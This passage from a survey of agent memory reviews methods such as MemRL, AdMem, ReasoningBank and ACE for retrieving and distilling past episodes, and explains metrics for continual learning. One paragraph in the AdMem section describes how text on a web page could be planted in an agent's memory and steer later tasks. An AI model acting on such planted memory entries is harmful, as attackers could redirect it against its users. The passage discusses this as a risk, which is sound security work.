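Similarity-based retrieval compares descriptions, and a description may leave out the detail that decides which method will work. Even when the detail is included, two descriptions can be almost identical, such as "refund a coat bought by card" and "refund a coat bought by card and voucher", which the agent has to handle differently. *AMA-Bench* (2026) traces some failures of existing memory systems to this kind of retrieval, which tends to miss causes and objective details in long trajectories. A system that added a graph of causes and a keyword search scored about 11% better on average than the strongest existing system.

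A successful episode can also be a bad example. Sarukkai and colleagues found that retrieving some trajectories led to failures, because the original attempts had succeeded despite poor decisions.

Whether an episode helps also depends on the model using it. Chen and colleagues compared five models with and without a short description of a related bug fix. The two strongest fixed fewer bugs with the description, and Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from 47.5% to 39.4%. The pattern held when the description came from the correct trajectory, so poor retrieval can't explain it. Chen and colleagues think these models would have found the fault anyway and that the description displaced their own reasoning. They ran each model only once.

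One remedy is to keep a tally of how tasks turn out when the agent has a given record. Sarukkai and colleagues scored each trajectory τ by

Q(τ) = Σᵢ oᵢ fᵢ(τ) / Σᵢ fᵢ(τ),

where oᵢ is 1 if task i succeeded and 0 if it failed, and fᵢ(τ) is how often the agent retrieved τ during that task. A trajectory that the agent retrieved six times in successful tasks and twice in failed ones scores 6/8, or 0.75. With selection methods of this kind, success in ALFWorld reached 93%. They calculated the scores after the training tasks and then fixed the collection, so the agent did not go on learning.

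### MemRL

In *MemRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026), the agent keeps the tally during its ordinary work. The model's weights stay fixed, and the system learns from rewards which stored episodes are worth retrieving. Each entry contains an embedding of the task description, a record of the attempt, and a utility Q, which estimates how well tasks go when the model receives that record. After a success, the record holds the full trajectory and a script of three to five general steps. After a failure, it holds the failed attempt and a comment on what went wrong. The scripts work as short procedures, so the store is not purely episodic.

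For a new task, the harness first takes the 5 or 10 most similar entries, ignoring any below a minimum similarity. If none qualifies, the model works without memory. The harness then ranks these candidates by

score = (1 − λ) · ŝ + λ · Q̂.

Here ŝ and Q̂ are the similarity and the utility, each standardised by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The weight λ was 0.5 in the main experiments. The top three or five entries go into the input, and in most benchmarks the harness marks whether each one records a success or a failure.

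Suppose the agent retrieves three past refunds for the coat bought partly with a voucher. The shoe refund has a similarity of 0.85 and a utility of −0.2, Ana's has 0.80 and 0.6, and a lamp refund has 0.60 and 0.1. Similarity alone would put the shoe refund first. If the agent instead standardises each measure over the three refunds and averages the two values for each refund, Ana's scores 0.89, the shoe refund −0.09 and the lamp refund −0.80.

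When the task ends, the harness updates the utility of every entry that it inserted:

Q_new = Q_old + α (r − Q_old),

where r is the reward and the learning rate α is 0.3. New entries start at 0. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as −1, an entry rises to 0.30 after one success and 0.51 after two, then falls to 0.06 after a failure. Each update shrinks the weight of all earlier results to 70% of what it was, so recent outcomes count most. The harness also stores the new attempt as an entry of its own.

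Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a given task and entry, Q approaches the true expected reward on average, and that the variance of Q settles at no more than α/(2 − α) times the variance of the reward, or about 18% for α = 0.3. Both results assume that the model, the way it is judged and the mix of tasks never change. A shop that replaces its payment system would break that assumption, but the fast update would probably lower the utility of outdated entries after a few failures.

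In the main experiment, the agent went through each set of tasks ten times. From the second pass on, its memory could contain earlier attempts at the same task. In a separate test, the experimenters froze the memory and gave the agent new tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. BigCodeBench contains programming problems, and Humanity's Last Exam contains hard academic questions.

| | Tenth pass: no memory | Tenth pass: similarity only | Tenth pass: MemRL | New tasks: no memory | New tasks: similarity only | New tasks: MemRL |
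|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 48.5 | 47.5 | 59.5 | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.8 |
| Operating-system tasks | 67.4 | 69.0 | 78.8 | 67.3 | 71.3 | 74.6 |
| Database tasks | 86.0 | 91.4 | 96.0 | 84.1 | 92.0 | 94.2 |
| ALFWorld | 77.7 | 88.7 | 94.9 | 83.6 | 95.0 | 97.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 35.7 | 43.0 | 57.0 | – | – | – |
| Average | 63.1 | 67.9 | 77.2 | 70.9 | 76.5 | 79.4 |

The tenth-pass scores reflect both learning and remembered answers. The questions in Humanity's Last Exam have little in common, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain on that benchmark to memorising individual solutions. A version that could only use feedback from the same question solved 61.0% of the questions at least once in ten passes, compared with 60.6% for the full system.

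The results on new tasks are better evidence that experience carried over. On these tasks, MemRL scored an average of 8.5 points higher than an agent without memory. Plain similarity search accounts for 5.6 of those points, and the utility scores and MemRL's other additions account for the remaining 2.9. In ALFWorld, MemRL's margin over similarity search was four tasks out of 140. Its advantage was larger with a weaker model. GPT-4o-mini solved 31.4% of the new ALFWorld tasks both without memory and with Memp, and 45.7% with MemRL.

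Success rose with utility, from 21.5% of tasks when the agent used entries from the lowest range of Q to 88.1% when it used entries from the highest. This doesn't prove that the entries caused the success, because an entry that mostly comes up for easy tasks also earns a high score. All the inserted entries also receive the same reward, even if the model used only one of them. About 12% of the entries with the highest utilities described failures. In one, a text-replacement command had left some settings unchanged because they were on commented-out lines, which the program ignores. The agent succeeded in all 19 attempts in which it received this entry.

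MemRL used about 32,000 tokens per question on Humanity's Last Exam, roughly the same as Memp. Updating a memory's utility is simple arithmetic and uses no tokens. Storing whole trajectories keeps almost everything, but inserting them into the prompt would use many more tokens in long software tasks.

*AdMem* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of shared credit by rewarding single actions. Before each action, the agent must state what it expects to happen. A second model compares this with the result and gives the action a reward of 0 or 1, so a good step in a failed task still earns credit. The harness ranks entries by utility multiplied by similarity, so an irrelevant entry ranks low even if its utility is high. New entries start with the maximum utility of 1 so that the agent tries them, and the harness drops entries that it rarely retrieves. The entries hold advice about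 how to act, so *AdMem* applies learned utility to procedural memory.

### Letting the agent search its complete log

Summaries and comments discard material before anyone knows what a later task will need. The alternative is to keep everything and give the agent a search tool. Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026), in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, built a simple version called GrepMem. The harness appends every message and tool result to a plain text file. When the context window is nearly full, the agent writes a summary and continues with only the summary and the original task. It can then search the file for patterns of characters. For example, the pattern "refund.*voucher" matches any line where "refund" comes before "voucher". The tool returns the matching lines with some surrounding text, or just counts them.

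The test of GrepMem used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with a context window of about 33,000 tokens. The model read streams of records up to 968,000 tokens long and saw the questions only afterwards. After training under each method, it answered 95–97% of the questions correctly with GrepMem, and at most 21% when the harness relied on summaries or hid old tool results. When the agent knew its research questions in advance, GrepMem's advantage over summaries shrank to 8.8 points because the agent could judge what to keep.

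Storing a log uses no tokens, but searches and their results do. On the stream tests, GrepMem still used 29% as many tokens as a memory in the style of MemGPT, an older design in which the agent maintains its own notes and archive. The streams suited text search because the questions were about exact values and counts. Yang and colleagues tested recall only within one long task, though a harness could keep the same file across tasks.

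Other systems give the agent more guidance. *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (2026) has the agent collect evidence from old conversations before it answers. The agent searches by keyword, saves any result that might matter, and tries different words until it has enough evidence. It must save results before searching again because each new search makes the previous results inaccessible. Each saved note contains the complete original conversation.

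In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, a post on the company Hatchery's blog, Kumar (2026) argues that agents should compress their experience only once they know the question. Kumar reports that an agent with database queries and search over its own event log matched or beat specialised memory systems on the major memory benchmarks. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) reports a similar result from a comparison of eight memory systems, in which an off-the-shelf agent harness that managed its memory through tool calls performed best across five families of tasks.

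A complete log is less useful when the agent doesn't know what to look for. An agent can answer Ana's question about her £25 by searching for her name or order number, but an earlier bug with the same cause as a new one may not share any distinctive words with it. Chen and colleagues let their agent search 300 raw software trajectories for one that might help with the current bug. It picked the labelled trajectory in only 22.2% of tasks, although others may also have been useful. Token use rose from 452,000 to 637,000 per task, and the agent fixed 22 bugs, compared with 23 without memory. A similarity search over short descriptions of the trajectories, with a model choosing among the top five, found the labelled one in 68.7% of tasks.

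## How are episodes turned into reusable procedures?

An agent turns episodes into a procedure by separating what will hold in later tasks from what was true only once. In most systems, a language model does this by reading one or more trajectories and writing instructions, rules or code. The procedure is usually much shorter than the trajectories and easier to apply to a new task. But a mistake in the procedure can affect every later task that uses it. Methods differ mainly in how they prevent or repair such mistakes.

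### From a trajectory to a procedure

*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software maintenance. A coding agent has to make a project work with a new release of a library. It runs the tests and traces the failure to a function removed in the new release. It replaces that function with its apparent successor throughout the project. A targeted test passes, but the full set of tests shows that the change has broken something else. The agent undoes the change and writes a small wrapper that supports the new release while keeping the old behaviour. It then runs the tests again, and they all pass.

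Much of this record, such as the file names and the wrapper's code, is useless in any other project. Removing these details leaves a debugging strategy of reproducing the failure first, keeping edits local, running a targeted test before the full set, and undoing any change that breaks something. An agent can follow this strategy in a project with different files and a different missing function.

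Automatic systems turn episodes into procedures in several steps. The harness selects which trajectories to learn from, often only the successful ones. Some systems also compare successes with failures to find what made the difference. A model then writes a general version, replacing specific names and numbers with descriptions or placeholders. Some systems check the result, for instance by running it if it is code. The harness stores the procedure with an embedding or a short description, and may later revise or delete it based on the results of later tasks. Many systems never revise their procedures, and according to *Memp*, most simply add new memories to the old ones.

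### Too narrow, too broad or false

Ana's refund shows why one trajectory is a weak basis for a procedure. The payment system twice rejected a £40 refund to her card, then accepted £25 to the card and £15 to her gift voucher. A model could draw any of these lessons from the record:

| Lesson | Fault | A case that exposes the fault |
|---|---|---|
| "To refund a kettle, send £25 to the card and £15 to the voucher." | Too narrow | Another customer returns a coat. |
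| "If the system rejects a refund, split it between the card and a voucher." | Too broad | The system rejects a refund because the card has expired. |
| "The system rejects card refunds above £30." | False | A customer who paid £60 by card gets all of it back on the card. |
| "Refund each payment method, up to the amount charged to it." | None so far | – |

All four lessons fit what happened to Ana. Reading her record more carefully can't rule out the £30 limit unless the error message happens to give the real reason, but a second episode, such as the £60 refund, can. However, an agent that follows the false lesson may stop attempting large card refunds and so never see the case that would correct it.

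### Early methods

The first systems of this kind date from 2023. Voyager, the Minecraft agent, stored its procedures as code. Unlike written advice, code can be run, so Voyager could test each program in the game and use the errors to improve it.

In *CLIN* (Majumder, Dalvi Mishra et al., 2023), an agent writes rules about cause and effect. Each rule states that one thing either "is necessary to" or "does not contribute to" another. The agent marks uncertain rules with "may" and well-supported ones with "should". After every attempt, it reads the latest trajectory and its recent lists of rules, then writes a new list. It also combines the rules from its best attempts into more general ones for use in new surroundings. For example, a rule about using a lighter to heat water in a metal pot became a rule about using any heat source on a container.

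Majumder and colleagues tested the agent on simulated science tasks such as boiling a liquid or growing a plant. The general rules raised its average first-attempt score in an environment it had not seen from 48.6 to 52.7. After several more attempts there, it scored 69.5, compared with 62.2 for an agent that started with no rules. When the model could write advice in any form, the average score was about 6 points lower.

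One lesson in the same experiments was too broad. The agent's memory contained the rule "Activating stove should be necessary to boil a substance", but gallium boils only in an oven or blast furnace. The memory also contained a more cautious rule about trying another heat source if the first is too weak. The agent kept retrieving the stove rule and failed the task, although it had found the gallium and done the other steps correctly.

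ExpeL, also from 2023, collected written insights from both successful and failed trajectories. Agent Workflow Memory (2024) extracted workflows only from tasks an agent had completed successfully on websites, and added them to the model's input for later tasks. Researchers have since used it as a standard baseline, and in several tests agents using it did worse than agents with no memory.

### What to store and when to change it

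*Memp* (August 2025) separately tested different ways of building, retrieving and updating procedures. To test building, the harness stored correct trajectories from the training tasks in one of three forms: the whole trajectory, a short general script that a model wrote from it, or both. Before each new task, it added the most similar entries to the input.

The table shows two of the results. The ALFWorld columns give the percentage of household tasks solved in the test set. The TravelPlanner columns give scores for meeting hard constraints on a trip, such as its budget.

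| Memory | ALFWorld: GPT-4o | ALFWorld: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ALFWorld: Qwen2.5-72B | TravelPlanner: GPT-4o | TravelPlanner: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | TravelPlanner: Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.1 | 35.0 | 41.3 | 12.9 | 33.1 | 7.3 |
| Script | 56.4 | 53.6 | 61.9 | 5.5 | 29.6 | 7.3 |
| Whole trajectory | 74.3 | 71.8 | 69.6 | 8.3 | 29.6 | 12.7 |
| Both | 77.9 | 74.7 | 77.2 | 9.8 | 30.1 | 14.2 |

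In ALFWorld, every kind of memory helped, and combining whole trajectories with scripts helped most. The combination also cut GPT-4o's steps per task from 24 to 15. Whole trajectories alone beat scripts alone on the test set with all three models, although *Memp* concludes that scripts generalise better to new tasks. Turning trajectories into scripts seems to have removed details that the agent needed.

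In TravelPlanner, memory made GPT-4o and Claude worse at meeting hard constraints, although GPT-4o's common-sense score rose from 71.9 to 79.9 with both forms of memory. The agent may have broken more constraints because it reused choices that had suited another traveller's budget.

The retrieval method mattered less. With GPT-4o on TravelPlanner, the common-sense score was 74.6 with randomly picked memories, 73.4 with those whose task descriptions were most similar, and 76.0 with those whose keywords were most similar. With Qwen, both kinds of targeted retrieval beat random choice by 2 to 4 points. Retrieving more memories at once helped up to a point, then hurt performance because the extra memories were less relevant and made the input longer.

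The harness updated the memory after each group of tasks. It either added every trajectory, added only the successful ones, or also repaired old entries. In a repair, the model receives a procedure and the failed trajectory it produced, then rewrites the procedure. All three methods improved later results. By the last group, repair scored 0.7 points higher and took 14 fewer steps than the next-best method. But repair relied on the benchmark to report which attempts had failed, and a deployed agent often gets no such report.

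A model can also use procedures built by another model. When the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B used a memory built by GPT-4o, it completed 5% more of the TravelPlanner tasks and took 1.6 fewer steps on average, with similar gains in ALFWorld. An expensive model could therefore work out procedures for a cheaper one to follow.

### Learning from failed attempts

A method that stores only successes can't record what to avoid. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had the agent learn from failures too, without telling it which attempts had failed. After each task, a model reads the trajectory and judges whether the attempt succeeded. If it did, the model extracts the strategies that worked, and if not, it extracts pitfalls and ways to avoid them. Each entry has a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of content. In the shop, the title might be "Check how the customer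 paid", with content explaining that a card refund can fail if part of the payment came from elsewhere. The harness adds the entries to the memory without merging or deleting any, and retrieves those from past tasks similar to the new one.

The main test used WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. The agent did the tasks in sequence, starting with an empty memory. The table shows the percentage it completed.

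| Memory | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5 | 46.7 | 41.7 |
| Whole trajectories (Synapse) | 42.1 | 47.7 | 42.6 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 44.1 | 47.6 | 40.8 |
| ReasoningBank | 48.8 | 53.9 | 46.3 |

ReasoningBank also raised the share of software bugs that Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed from 34.2% to 38.8%. On the shopping site, it cut successful attempts from an average of 6.8 steps to 4.7 but shortened failed attempts less, which suggests that the agent was finding better routes and not just giving up sooner.

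Lessons from failures account for part of the gain. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone, and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well. Adding failures gained only about six tasks out of 187, so the evidence that they help is fairly weak. Adding failures to Agent Workflow Memory lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%, probably because an agent that follows a workflow copied from a failed attempt repeats the failure.

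The model that judged success was right only 72.7% of the time, but its errors did little harm. When Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%, the agent's scores were similar, though a perfect judge gave the best result. The agent may still learn something useful about one part of a task when the judge is wrong about the whole task.

They also had the agent attempt each task five times and compare the attempts before writing its lessons. Differences between attempts at the same task are easier to interpret than differences between tasks. The score on the shopping tasks rose from 49.7% to 53.0%, counting one randomly chosen attempt per task. This method requires about five times as much work, and it is better suited to a simulated website, where tasks can be repeated, than to a real shop, where an action such as refunding a customer can be done only once.

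*Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents* (Forouzandeh, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for revising procedures by comparing their successes and failures. Each procedure lists its goal, the conditions in which it applies, its actions and the expected end state, and the harness counts how often it has worked. Once a procedure has at least three successes and three failures, a model looks for differences between them and can then add a condition, reorder the actions, or split the procedure in two. In the shop, this could narrow the advice to split any rejected refund so that it applies only to orders with more than one payment method.

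Their system condensed 2,851 ALFWorld trajectories into 187 procedures. Using Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, it solved 90.3% of tasks in new surroundings, but 85.7% without the comparison step. Database queries benefited less. The agent reused procedures in 51% of them, compared with 78% of familiar household tasks, because each database has its own column names and most queries take only two or three actions.

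### Editing a playbook item by item

When a model repeatedly rewrites its whole memory, it can lose what it has learned. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) documented this in Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier system in which the model rewrote one long text of advice after each task. On AppWorld, the set of errands in simulated apps, the text had grown to 18,282 tokens by the 60th update, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model cut the text to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no advice.

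ACE keeps a list of separate items, called a playbook. An item can be a strategy, a fact about a tool or a common mistake. Each item has an ID and two counters for how often the agent found it helpful or harmful. After a task, the agent reports which items helped or misled it. A second call to the same model, the "reflector", extracts lessons from the trajectory, and a third, the "curator", turns them into a few new items. Ordinary code then merges these into the playbook and uses embeddings to remove near-duplicates. Since no model rewrites the full list, one bad update can't erase it.

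On AppWorld, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4 without a playbook. It scored 56.1 when it worked through the test tasks in order and updated the playbook after each one, using only feedback from the apps, such as whether its code ran. Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 51.9. ACE's headline score of 59.5 includes an earlier round of learning on separate training tasks.

ACE scored 59.4 with up to five passes through the training tasks and access to the correct answers. It scored 56.8 with a single pass, and 55.1 with a single pass and no reflector. Most of the improvement over the baseline of 42.4 therefore came from the basic playbook.

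Two tests on financial documents show how much the method depends on feedback. On labeling figures in company reports, the model scored 70.7% without a playbook and 76.7% when it received the correct answer after each question. Without reliable feedback, its score fell to 67.3% because it stored lessons from wrong answers it had no way to identify. On the other test, which required calculations, it improved from 67.5% to 78.5% without seeing the correct answers.

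Zhang and colleagues argue that people benefit from concise general rules, whereas language models do better with long, detailed advice from which they can pick what is relevant. The ALFWorld scores for scripts are consistent with this. The longer input also costs less than its length suggests, because the playbook stays the same between calls and the provider can reuse most of the computation. In one test with GPT-5.1, this reduced the cost of input tokens by 82.6%. But the advantage of detail depends on the task. They note that a single rule may be enough for a number puzzle with one fixed strategy.

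### Which step deserves the credit?

When a thirty-step task fails, the result doesn't show which step was at fault. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it also affects successes. Ana got her money, so a method that scores tasks as a whole would count the entire trajectory as good, including the two rejected requests.

AdMem (Wang et al., June 2026, revised November) judges each action by comparing its result with the one the agent predicted. Before the first request, the agent would have to predict in writing that £40 would reach Ana's card. The system returns an error, so the critic, a second copy of the model, gives the action a reward of 0. The critic then writes an entry describing the situation, the action, the outcome and a better alternative, such as looking up the payment first. The lookup returns the list of payments the agent expected, so the critic gives it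 a reward of 1.

Some actions can't be judged immediately. If the agent sets itself a sub-goal, the critic waits until the agent declares the sub-goal finished and then judges the plan by everything that happened in between. It judges the plan for the whole task when the task ends.

Each reward also changes the utility of the entries that the agent had retrieved before acting. AdMem assumes that an action succeeds if at least one of these entries helps:

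P(success) = 1 − (1 − v₁s₁)(1 − v₂s₂)…(1 − vₙsₙ)

Here vᵢ is the utility of entry i, between 0 and 1, and sᵢ is the similarity between its original situation and the present one. Suppose the agent retrieves two entries, one with utility 0.9 and similarity 0.8, the other with utility 0.5 and similarity 0.6. The predicted chance of success is 1 − 0.28 × 0.70, or about 80%. If the action fails, the first utility drops by 0.0029 and the second by 0.0009. If it succeeds, they rise by 0.0007 and 0.0002. Failure changes the utilities more because it implies that neither entry helped, whereas success could be due to either one.

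These changes are tiny compared with those in MemRL, where a single result moves an entry's utility 30% of the way towards the reward. An AdMem entry that starts with a utility of 1 and is retrieved for 100 failed actions, each time with a similarity of 0.8, would still be at about 0.74. The formula also gives memory too much credit because it leaves out the chance that the agent would have succeeded without it. It also attributes the outcome to a retrieved entry even if the agent ignored that entry.

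Wang and colleagues tested AdMem on 707 tasks in eight environments, including household chores, text adventures and online shopping. In each environment, Claude Haiku 4.5 did all the tasks in a row without a memory reset. It solved 441 with AdMem, 388 with no memory between tasks, and 312 with Agent Workflow Memory. The clearest gain was on planning puzzles, where it solved 46 of 60 with AdMem and 20 without memory. In online shopping and science experiments, it solved two fewer tasks with AdMem than without memory. These tasks have less in common with one another, so the agent could reuse less from earlier ones.

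Agent Workflow Memory probably did poorly for two reasons. First, it stores workflows without distinguishing mistaken ones from sound ones and never deletes anything, so the agent may keep retrieving a mistake for the rest of the run. Second, its original tests used websites, where consecutive tasks often involve the same pages, while most of these environments are less regular.

It isn't clear how much of AdMem's gain comes from judging single actions, because the system also gives the agent tools for planning and for summarising finished sub-goals. On 20 text adventures, the agent solved 8 with no memory and 8 with the planning tools alone. With the procedural memory alone, it solved 4, then 5 and 6 when it repeated the whole set. With everything together, it solved 9, 10 and 12 over the same three passes. Judging each action was not enough to make the memory useful on its own. Forgetting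 probably contributed little in these games, since AdMem deletes an entry only after at least 500 rounds of retrieval and one pass allows at most 600 steps. All these results come from single runs. In the worst case, AdMem took about twice as long per step and made three times as many calls to the model.

An agent that writes its own procedures into memory is also open to attack. Text on a web page can enter the critic's input as the outcome of an action, become part of an entry, and influence the agent in a later task. Wang and colleagues point out that giving new entries the maximum utility makes this easier, because the agent will retrieve a planted entry before there is any evidence about it. They did not test such attacks.

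### Skill files written from experience

People write many skill files by hand, but an agent can also produce them from its own work. For Ana's refund, the file might have a description ("Use when a customer returns something and wants the money back"), the steps, and a warning not to retry a rejected request unchanged. Unlike a loose list of lessons, a skill file keeps everything about one kind of task together, and a person can review it before other agents use it.

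*AutoSkill* (March 2026) builds and revises skills from experience. One of its sample files covers rewriting a text more professionally. Its main workflow section is empty, and the useful content is two rules about the form of the output and eleven things to avoid, such as adding an introductory phrase, offering several versions or asking for clarification. A list like this probably grows as each user correction becomes another prohibition.

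The sample also shows that lessons can conflict when a skill combines them. One rule requires the output to be a single sentence or a short paragraph, and another forbids leaving out any detail of the original. An agent can follow both for a two-line email but not for a three-page report. The first rule most likely came from requests about short texts and needs a condition on length. Adding more corrections won't fix this unless the system also checks whether existing rules conflict.

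### Consolidation between sessions

The methods described so far mostly update memory right after a task or a group of tasks. A harness can also wait until the agent is idle and then have the model reread many sessions together, somewhat as the brain replays experiences during sleep. The user doesn't have to wait for this work, and the model can compare episodes that happened weeks apart. If it read about Ana's refund alongside a £60 refund that went through, it could reject the supposed £30 limit.

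In related work, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025, *Sleep-time Compute*) gave a model material in advance and let it work out useful results before any questions arrived. On two sets of mathematical problems, the model then needed about a fifth of the usual computation at question time to reach the same accuracy. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on one set and 18% on the other. When several questions concerned the same material, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5.

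The model in these experiments was preparing given material, not revising memories of its own past tasks. Preparation helped most when the questions were easy to predict, and the same is probably true of revising memories. Refund requests are predictable, so a shop's agent can prepare a good procedure for them. It is harder to predict which details of an unusual complaint will matter later, so a harness that consolidates memory should also keep the original records. If the model has the transcripts, as it does in Anthropic's "dreams" job, it can check a lesson against what happened.

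## How is learning across a sequence of tasks measured?

Researchers measure learning across a sequence by comparing an agent's scores on the same tasks after different amounts of experience. The most common measures come from research before 2025 on neural networks that train on one task after another, but they also work for agents with external memory. Benchmarks for agents have since added a simpler test, which compares an agent's performance with and without its accumulated memory.

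### The performance matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed testing a model on every task each time it finishes learning one. The scores form a matrix R, where Rᵢ,ⱼ is the score on task j after the model has learned tasks 1 to i. A separate list b holds the model's score on each task before it starts the first one. They measured b on an untrained network, which can do little more than guess. A language model can already do many tasks, so b for an agent should be measured using the same model and harness with an empty memory.

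Suppose the shop's agent works through a batch of refund requests, then a batch of exchanges, then a batch of lost parcels. Before the first batch and after each one, the shop tests it on 20 new requests of each kind. The agent can read its memory during a test but not add to it, so it doesn't learn from the tests. The table shows the share of test requests it handles correctly.

| Experience so far | Task 1: refunds | Task 2: exchanges | Task 3: lost parcels |
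|---|---|---|---|
| None (b) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Task 1 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Tasks 1 and 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Tasks 1, 2 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Average performance is the mean of the last row. For n tasks,

average performance = (Rₙ,₁ + Rₙ,₂ + … + Rₙ,ₙ) / n.

The average here is (0.50 + 0.75 + 0.70) / 3 = 0.65. Like a high total reward, a high average doesn't show that the agent has learned anything. It may also hide uneven results, as *Beyond Static Models* (2026) points out. The agent here still fails half of its refund requests.

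Forward transfer is the effect of earlier experience on tasks the agent has not yet met:

forward transfer = Σ (Rᵢ₋₁,ᵢ − bᵢ) / (n − 1), for i from 2 to n.

After the refunds, the agent scores 0.55 on exchanges, compared with 0.50 with no experience. After refunds and exchanges, it scores 0.45 on lost parcels, compared with 0.30. Forward transfer is the average of the two differences, 0.05 and 0.15, which is +0.10. The formula uses the score from just before the agent starts each task, so any improvement must come from earlier tasks. It leaves out task 1 because no task comes before it.

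Backward transfer is the effect of later experience on tasks the agent learned earlier:

backward transfer = Σ (Rₙ,ᵢ − Rᵢ,ᵢ) / (n − 1), for i from 1 to n − 1.

The refund score falls from 0.70 just after the refund batch to 0.50 at the end, and the exchange score falls from 0.80 to 0.75. The mean of these two changes, −0.20 and −0.05, is −0.125. The negative sign means that later work made the agent worse at earlier tasks on average, although it is still better at both than it was with no experience.

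Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measured forgetting from the best earlier score:

forgetting = Σ (best earlier score on task j − Rₙ,ⱼ) / (n − 1), for j from 1 to n − 1.

In the shop, both scores peaked right after their own batch, so mean forgetting is 0.125, the same size as backward transfer. The two can differ if a score peaks later. In an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, the score on the first task is 0.7 after learning that task, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after the next three. Backward transfer is -0.2, but forgetting is 0.3, because learning the second task raised the score before later tasks lowered it.

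### Limits of the matrix

Each of these numbers is an average over few tests. With 20 requests per test, the gain of 0.05 on exchanges amounts to a single request, which could easily be luck. Measured forgetting also tends to be too high, because the best of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. If an agent's real ability never changes but it scores 0.55, 0.70 and 0.60 on three tests, its measured forgetting is 0.10, the drop from 0.70 to 0.60.

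Low forgetting isn't a good result on its own, because an agent that never learns has nothing to forget. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore added a measure of "intransigence", the failure to learn new tasks. It is how far the agent's score on a task, just after learning it, falls below that of a reference model trained on all the tasks so far at once. If the reference model scored 0.85 on lost parcels, the shop's agent, which scored 0.70, would have an intransigence of 0.15.

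Low forward transfer also needs careful interpretation. *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) notes that forward transfer is trivially zero if the tasks share no outputs or structure and the test comes before any practice on the new task. When tasks are unrelated, zero is the best result to expect, according to *ARROW* (2026), and a negative value means that earlier learning is interfering with the new task.

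The matrix also describes only one order of the tasks, and filling it takes many attempts. For 120 tasks, the harness would have to run 121 rounds of 120 tests, or 14,520 attempts. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this number by repeatedly testing a single task, called the probe. The agent attempts the probe with no experience, again after five tasks expected to help with it, and then at intervals of 6 to 12 tasks. The probe attempts don't add to its memory.

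PATH-Bench calculates forward transfer as the mean of the probe scores after the second, minus the first score. Backward transfer is the average rise of those later scores above the second score, with falls counted as zero, and forgetting is their average fall below it, with rises counted as zero. Suppose the probe scores are 0.40, 0.60, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.45. Forward transfer is +0.15, backward transfer is 0.03 and forgetting is 0.08. Separating rises from falls shows changes that would otherwise cancel out, but an agent whose scores only fluctuate at random will also seem to have both backward transfer and forgetting. Subtracting forgetting from backward transfer gives −0.05, the average change since the second probe, which is less affected by random fluctuations.

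### One name for different formulas

Papers often give the same name to different calculations. Zheng and colleagues calculate forward transfer from the score just after the agent has learned a task, so their measure includes what the agent learned from the task itself. Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues (*Don't forget, there is more than forgetting*, 2018) average the scores on all tasks the agent has not yet encountered and subtract nothing. Qiu, Li and colleagues (*LifeMem*, 2026) express backward transfer as a percentage of the earlier score. The table applies these formulas to the shop's agent.

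| Measure | Source | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward transfer | Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | Score just before learning a task, minus score with no experience | +0.10 |
| Forward transfer | Zheng and colleagues | Score just after learning a task, minus score with no experience | +0.35 |
| Forward transfer | Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues | Mean of all scores on tasks not yet met | 0.43 |
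| Backward transfer | Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | Final score minus score just after learning | −0.125 |
| Backward transfer | Qiu and colleagues | The same difference, divided by the score just after learning | −17% |

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues dropped the baseline so that their measure could never be negative, but without it the result is weak evidence of transfer. In their image-recognition experiment, all five training methods scored 0.10, the score expected from guessing among ten classes. *FreeMOCA* (2026) still defines forward transfer without the baseline.

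The percentage version gives more weight to tasks the agent does badly. A fall from 0.10 to 0.05 counts as −50% and one from 0.80 to 0.75 as −6%, although the agent loses the same number of requests in both. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) likewise allows transfer to be measured as a ratio or a difference, and the choice can change which of two agents looks better.

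In research on robots, forward transfer often means learning faster. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, compare a robot's average success rate while it practises a task, A, with that of a robot that practises only that task, A₀:

forward transfer = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

If the averages are 0.70 and 0.60, forward transfer is 0.25, even if both robots end up equally good. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists this measure for robots. For non-robotic environments, it lists a different measure, also called forward transfer, which compares a task's score before and after the system trains on another task.

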